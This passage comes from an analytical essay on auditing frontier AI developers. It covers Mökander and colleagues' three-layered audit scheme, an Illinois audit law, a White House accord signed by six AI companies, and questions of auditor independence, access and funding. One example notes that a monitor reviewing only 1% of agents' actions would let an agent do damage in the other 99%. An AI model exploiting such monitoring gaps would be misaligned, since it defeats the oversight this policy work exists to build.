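This is mainly a compliance audit, and the company writes much of the standard. As NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) notes, the auditor confirms that companies comply with their own frameworks. For example, one developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that completes 20% of a set of dangerous biology tasks, while another sets its limit at 60%. Both can pass if they respect their limits, although the second has accepted far more risk. An auditor would need permission to judge the limits themselves, which is why the three-layered proposal also calls for open-ended risk audits.

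The penalties are modest. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that, and it could be less than the price of a thorough audit. Bad publicity may be a stronger incentive to comply.

The law could also change before anyone carries out an audit under it. New York's legislature first passed a similar requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to NYU Stern. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws of this kind.

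A federal law would not necessarily end the Illinois audits. Illinois lets developers follow a federal standard instead, but only if that standard includes a matching audit requirement, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a part on independent verification, but it is only a discussion draft.

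### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the "four layers of controls and audits" they agreed to:

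1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks that the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

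These four differ from the layers in the 2023 proposal, despite the similar name. All four concern the company that trains the model, and most would fall within a governance audit. None covers products that other companies build.

The external auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is easier than assessing whether they are good enough. If a company intends its monitoring software to review 1% of its agents' actions, and the software does so, the control is operating as intended, even though an agent could still do a lot of damage in the other 99%.

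*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the same day that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

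In early December, the companies agreed on dates with a White House task force. According to Stan of The Next Web, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The schedule has no deadline for the auditors to finish.

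The auditor may therefore arrive a month before there are standards to check the controls against. The company could ask the auditor to comment on its draft standards, but the auditor would later be judging its own advice.

The auditor's job is also unclear. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement describing an auditor who will "monitor model safety", while the accord describes one who checks controls. The first is work for a model auditor and the second for a governance auditor, so a company could probably keep its promise by hiring either.

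### Why most applications would go without an audit

A handful of companies train the most advanced models, but many more build products on them. Mökander and colleagues therefore want governance and model audits to be compulsory for every provider, and application audits to be used more selectively. They do not say who would choose which products to audit, or how.

Auditing only selected applications has a serious drawback, because the harms that depend most on an application audit are the least certain to be covered. The compulsory audits of the developer and the model deal with leaks of training data, for example, but discrimination mostly shows up in the applications. If nobody selects a hiring program for an audit, the scheme gives job applicants little protection.

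Suppose there are 10,000 products, 200 of which discriminate unlawfully, and auditors can examine 500 a year. If they choose at random and never miss a case, they will find about ten:

200 × 500 / 10,000 = 10

Auditors can find more of the offending products by starting with those that make important decisions about people. If the 1,000 riskiest products include 150 of the 200 offending ones, auditing 500 of them at random would find about 75. But the other 125 would remain on sale, and the auditors would need a list of products, which nobody has. The chance of an audit might also persuade some developers to test their own products.

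Existing regulators, such as those that approve medical devices, could do some of the auditing. But many products, such as customer service chatbots, have no approval process that an audit could be added to.

Mökander and colleagues also suggest that providers require application audits as a condition of using their models. A provider knows who its customers are, so it could enforce this fairly easily. But a provider that did so alone might lose customers to a less demanding rival, and providers could not enforce the condition on a developer who had downloaded an open-weight model. The condition is also hard to reconcile with selective audits, unless the provider requires them only for risky uses.

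Governance and model auditors could eventually have too much to audit as well. Mökander and colleagues warn that governance audits make sense only while few organisations can train and distribute large models. If providers personalised a model for each user, model auditors would have many versions to examine.

The Illinois law avoids this problem by setting high thresholds. But if researchers learned to train equally capable models with a third of the computing, a model that now takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need about 0.7 × 10²⁶. Its developer would then escape the audit even though the model would be no safer.

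### What providers keep from auditors and the public

Mökander and colleagues note that some providers let outsiders use certain models only through a programming interface and do not release others at all. Providers may also withhold training data, test methods and security details. They have some good reasons, since a leak could help thieves, expose customers' private information or give a competitor an advantage.

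These reasons justify care about who sees the evidence, but they do not justify keeping auditors out. METR's work at Anthropic shows that deep access is possible, but the company can still decide how much to offer. There is a dispute, for example, over whether OpenAI limited Apollo Research to one part of one model's training. The accord's commitment to an external auditor includes no minimum level of access.

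Publishing the results is harder. Under the Illinois law, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. Redacting the report is reasonable for the public but less so for the officials who enforce the law. If an auditor finds an easy way to steal a model, the developer should not publish that method, but the attorney general needs to know how serious the weakness is.

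A state could solve this by requiring a full report for officials and a redacted one for everyone else. The auditor could also review the developer's redactions and say publicly whether they hide anything that affects the conclusions. Readers would then know whether the published verdict was misleading without seeing the secret itself.

The closed "clean rooms" described earlier could also help with access, because they let specialists examine sensitive files without taking copies away. Illinois requires developers to keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, so a later auditor should be able to check whether an old weakness has come back.

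The same law bans contracts that stop covered employees from disclosing violations, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report them internally. An auditor who reads those reports could learn about a risky project that managers had left off the official list.

Secrecy is therefore a reason to control access carefully, but the main obstacle to the audits is that most providers can still refuse them. The Illinois duty will reduce that obstacle in 2028 for the companies it covers.

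### Whether an auditor can be independent and still collaborate

The three-layered proposal calls for auditors who are both external and collaborative. They can be both as long as the company helps only by providing evidence and explaining it.

But Mökander and colleagues also want auditors to help reduce risks and shape the design of future models. Suppose an auditor finds that a provider's monitoring software misses half of its agents' actions, and helps the engineers design a replacement. If the replacement also misses some actions, the auditor has a reason to overlook the problem at next year's audit, because they helped design the software.

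Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a similar concern about firms that evaluate controls they helped to design. This conflict of interest is real. Financial auditors face it too, and many countries restrict the consulting they can do for companies they audit. Desai's call for accreditation warrants caution, however, because Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits, and such companies would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors.

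A sensible rule would let the auditor describe a fault and say what a repair must achieve, but leave the design of the repair to the company or a different adviser. The drawback is that the person who found the fault may understand it best, but without the rule the audit becomes less independent every year.

Auditors of leading AI companies also have a financial conflict of interest, because losing a client would hurt them more than it would hurt most accounting firms. An accounting firm with 600 equally large clients loses about 0.2% of its revenue if one leaves, while a firm whose only clients are the six signatories of the White House accord loses 17%.

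The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that auditors put their reputations at risk when they approve a company's records. The coalition, an advocacy group that supports audits, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example also counts against the argument, because Andersen approved the accounts despite the risk to its reputation.

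Under the accord, the external auditor will report to a committee of independent directors, so an executive cannot easily bury a finding. But the directors owe their duties to the company, and the accord does not commit them to publishing what they learn.

### Who would do the audits, and who would pay

Mökander and colleagues list five ways to organise independent audits, each based on an existing institution:

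| Who audits | Who pays | Existing example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private firm, which the provider chooses | The provider | Accounting firms | The firm may go easy on its client |
| A government agency | Government, industry or both | The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines | Delays, and other countries may reject its verdicts |
| An independent industry body | Member companies, through fees | The British Safety Council, in workers' health and safety | Members may press for lenient rules |
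| A non-profit organisation | Public grants and donations | The Rainforest Alliance, in forestry | Its income may be small or uncertain |
| An international organisation | Member countries | The International Atomic Energy Agency, in nuclear medicine | Governments may not agree on what to check |

The paper discusses the drawbacks of only the first two types of auditor in the table, the private firm and the government agency. The dangers in the other rows result from how those auditors are funded. Private firms have an advantage in a fast-moving field because competition pushes them to improve their methods.

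Mökander and colleagues leave open who should carry out the audits and argue that their scheme does not depend on the answer, since any external auditor could use it. That is hard to reconcile with their own statement that no auditing procedure is stronger than the institutions behind it, because a lenient auditor could follow every step and still protect a client. In their conclusion, however, they recommend that providers set up and fund an independent industry body.

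So far, governments have mostly chosen the first arrangement, in which the developer hires the auditor, as in Illinois and under the White House accord. But other kinds of organisation already do some of the work, including a government body (the AI Security Institute) and a non-profit (METR).

Combining different kinds of auditor may work better than choosing one. A government institute is well placed to test whether a model can break into networks, because it can consult security agencies. A private firm with experience of corporate audits could examine board minutes and access records.

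It would also help if developers paid for audits without choosing the auditors. Illinois can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. A state could collect similar fees to pay for audits and assign an auditing firm to each developer. Developers could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

### Whether there are enough qualified auditors

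The Illinois law requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. These skills usually belong to different people. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine governance and controls. The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor.

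A rough calculation suggests where the shortage would be worst. If an audit of one provider and its main models took ten specialists three months, annual audits of the six signatories would keep about 15 people busy:

6 × 10 × 3 / 12 = 15

If an application audit took two people one month, 500 audits a year would require about 83 full-time auditors. They would also need to understand medicine, hiring, banking and any other field the products are used in. These numbers are guesses, and quarterly tests of every new model would increase the first figure considerably. But audits at the provider layer need so few people that a shortage of auditors is, by itself, a weak reason not to start there.

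Finding independent auditors may be harder. Experts in this field often move between AI companies and the organisations that study or regulate them. Two people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* have since joined AI companies, one Anthropic and the other OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, but an auditor who hopes to work for a client later has a conflict of interest, so a contract might require a waiting period before the auditor can join the client.

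States have begun to decide who may work as an AI auditor. According to the Transparency Coalition, California's legislators passed two bills on the subject in 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency is to bring experts together to set standards. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has told a state commission to study licensing and recommend legislation that lawmakers could consider in early 2027.

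A register of auditors could keep out firms that sell easy approval, but it could also exclude useful critics if the law defines an audit too broadly. The doctors and researchers who tested ChatGPT Health through its ordinary website did not need a licence or OpenAI's permission, and a registration fee might discourage similar work.

Auditors with different skills can also work together. Desai describes a joint service from the accountants' association AICPA and the certification company AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The service therefore includes parts of both a governance audit and an application audit, but selling it commercially does not show that combining them finds more faults.

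### Turning the scheme into a method

The 2023 article does not give even a qualified auditor full instructions. *AI Trust OS* (2026) objects, fairly, that the framework sets out what to audit but not how to do it at scale. An auditor needs to know how many tests to run, what error rate is unacceptable, which records to sample and how soon to repeat the work, and the article mostly leaves these decisions to others.

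Mökander and colleagues can reply that they wrote an early blueprint to start a discussion, and that methods for each kind of audit already existed. Later work, such as Gomez and colleagues' tests of company controls and the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, has supplied more detail. Scale is also not much of a problem with six providers, because an audit team can design its work around each company, as auditors of large corporations do.

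The objection is much stronger for applications. Here, software could do the first round of checks. If a test query costs one cent, an auditor could send 1,000 queries to each of 10,000 products for $100,000:

10,000 × 1,000 × $0.01 = $100,000

Human auditors could then examine the products with the most worrying results. Fewer products would go entirely unchecked, but many run inside companies, where an outsider cannot send queries. The software would also need separate criteria for judging the answers of each kind of product, since a response that suits a bank's customers may be wrong for a patient.

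Auditors would also have to decide what to test for, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on the key risks. Automation makes tests cheaper to run, but it does not improve a bad test.

A small trial is the best way to find out what works. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins, so that they have time to fix problems. A provider could invite one of its customers to take part, so that auditors could examine the company, the model and a product together. If the auditors published how long each step took, what evidence they could not get and which faults they found only by sharing results, other companies would have a real example to follow, which would be more useful than a blueprint.
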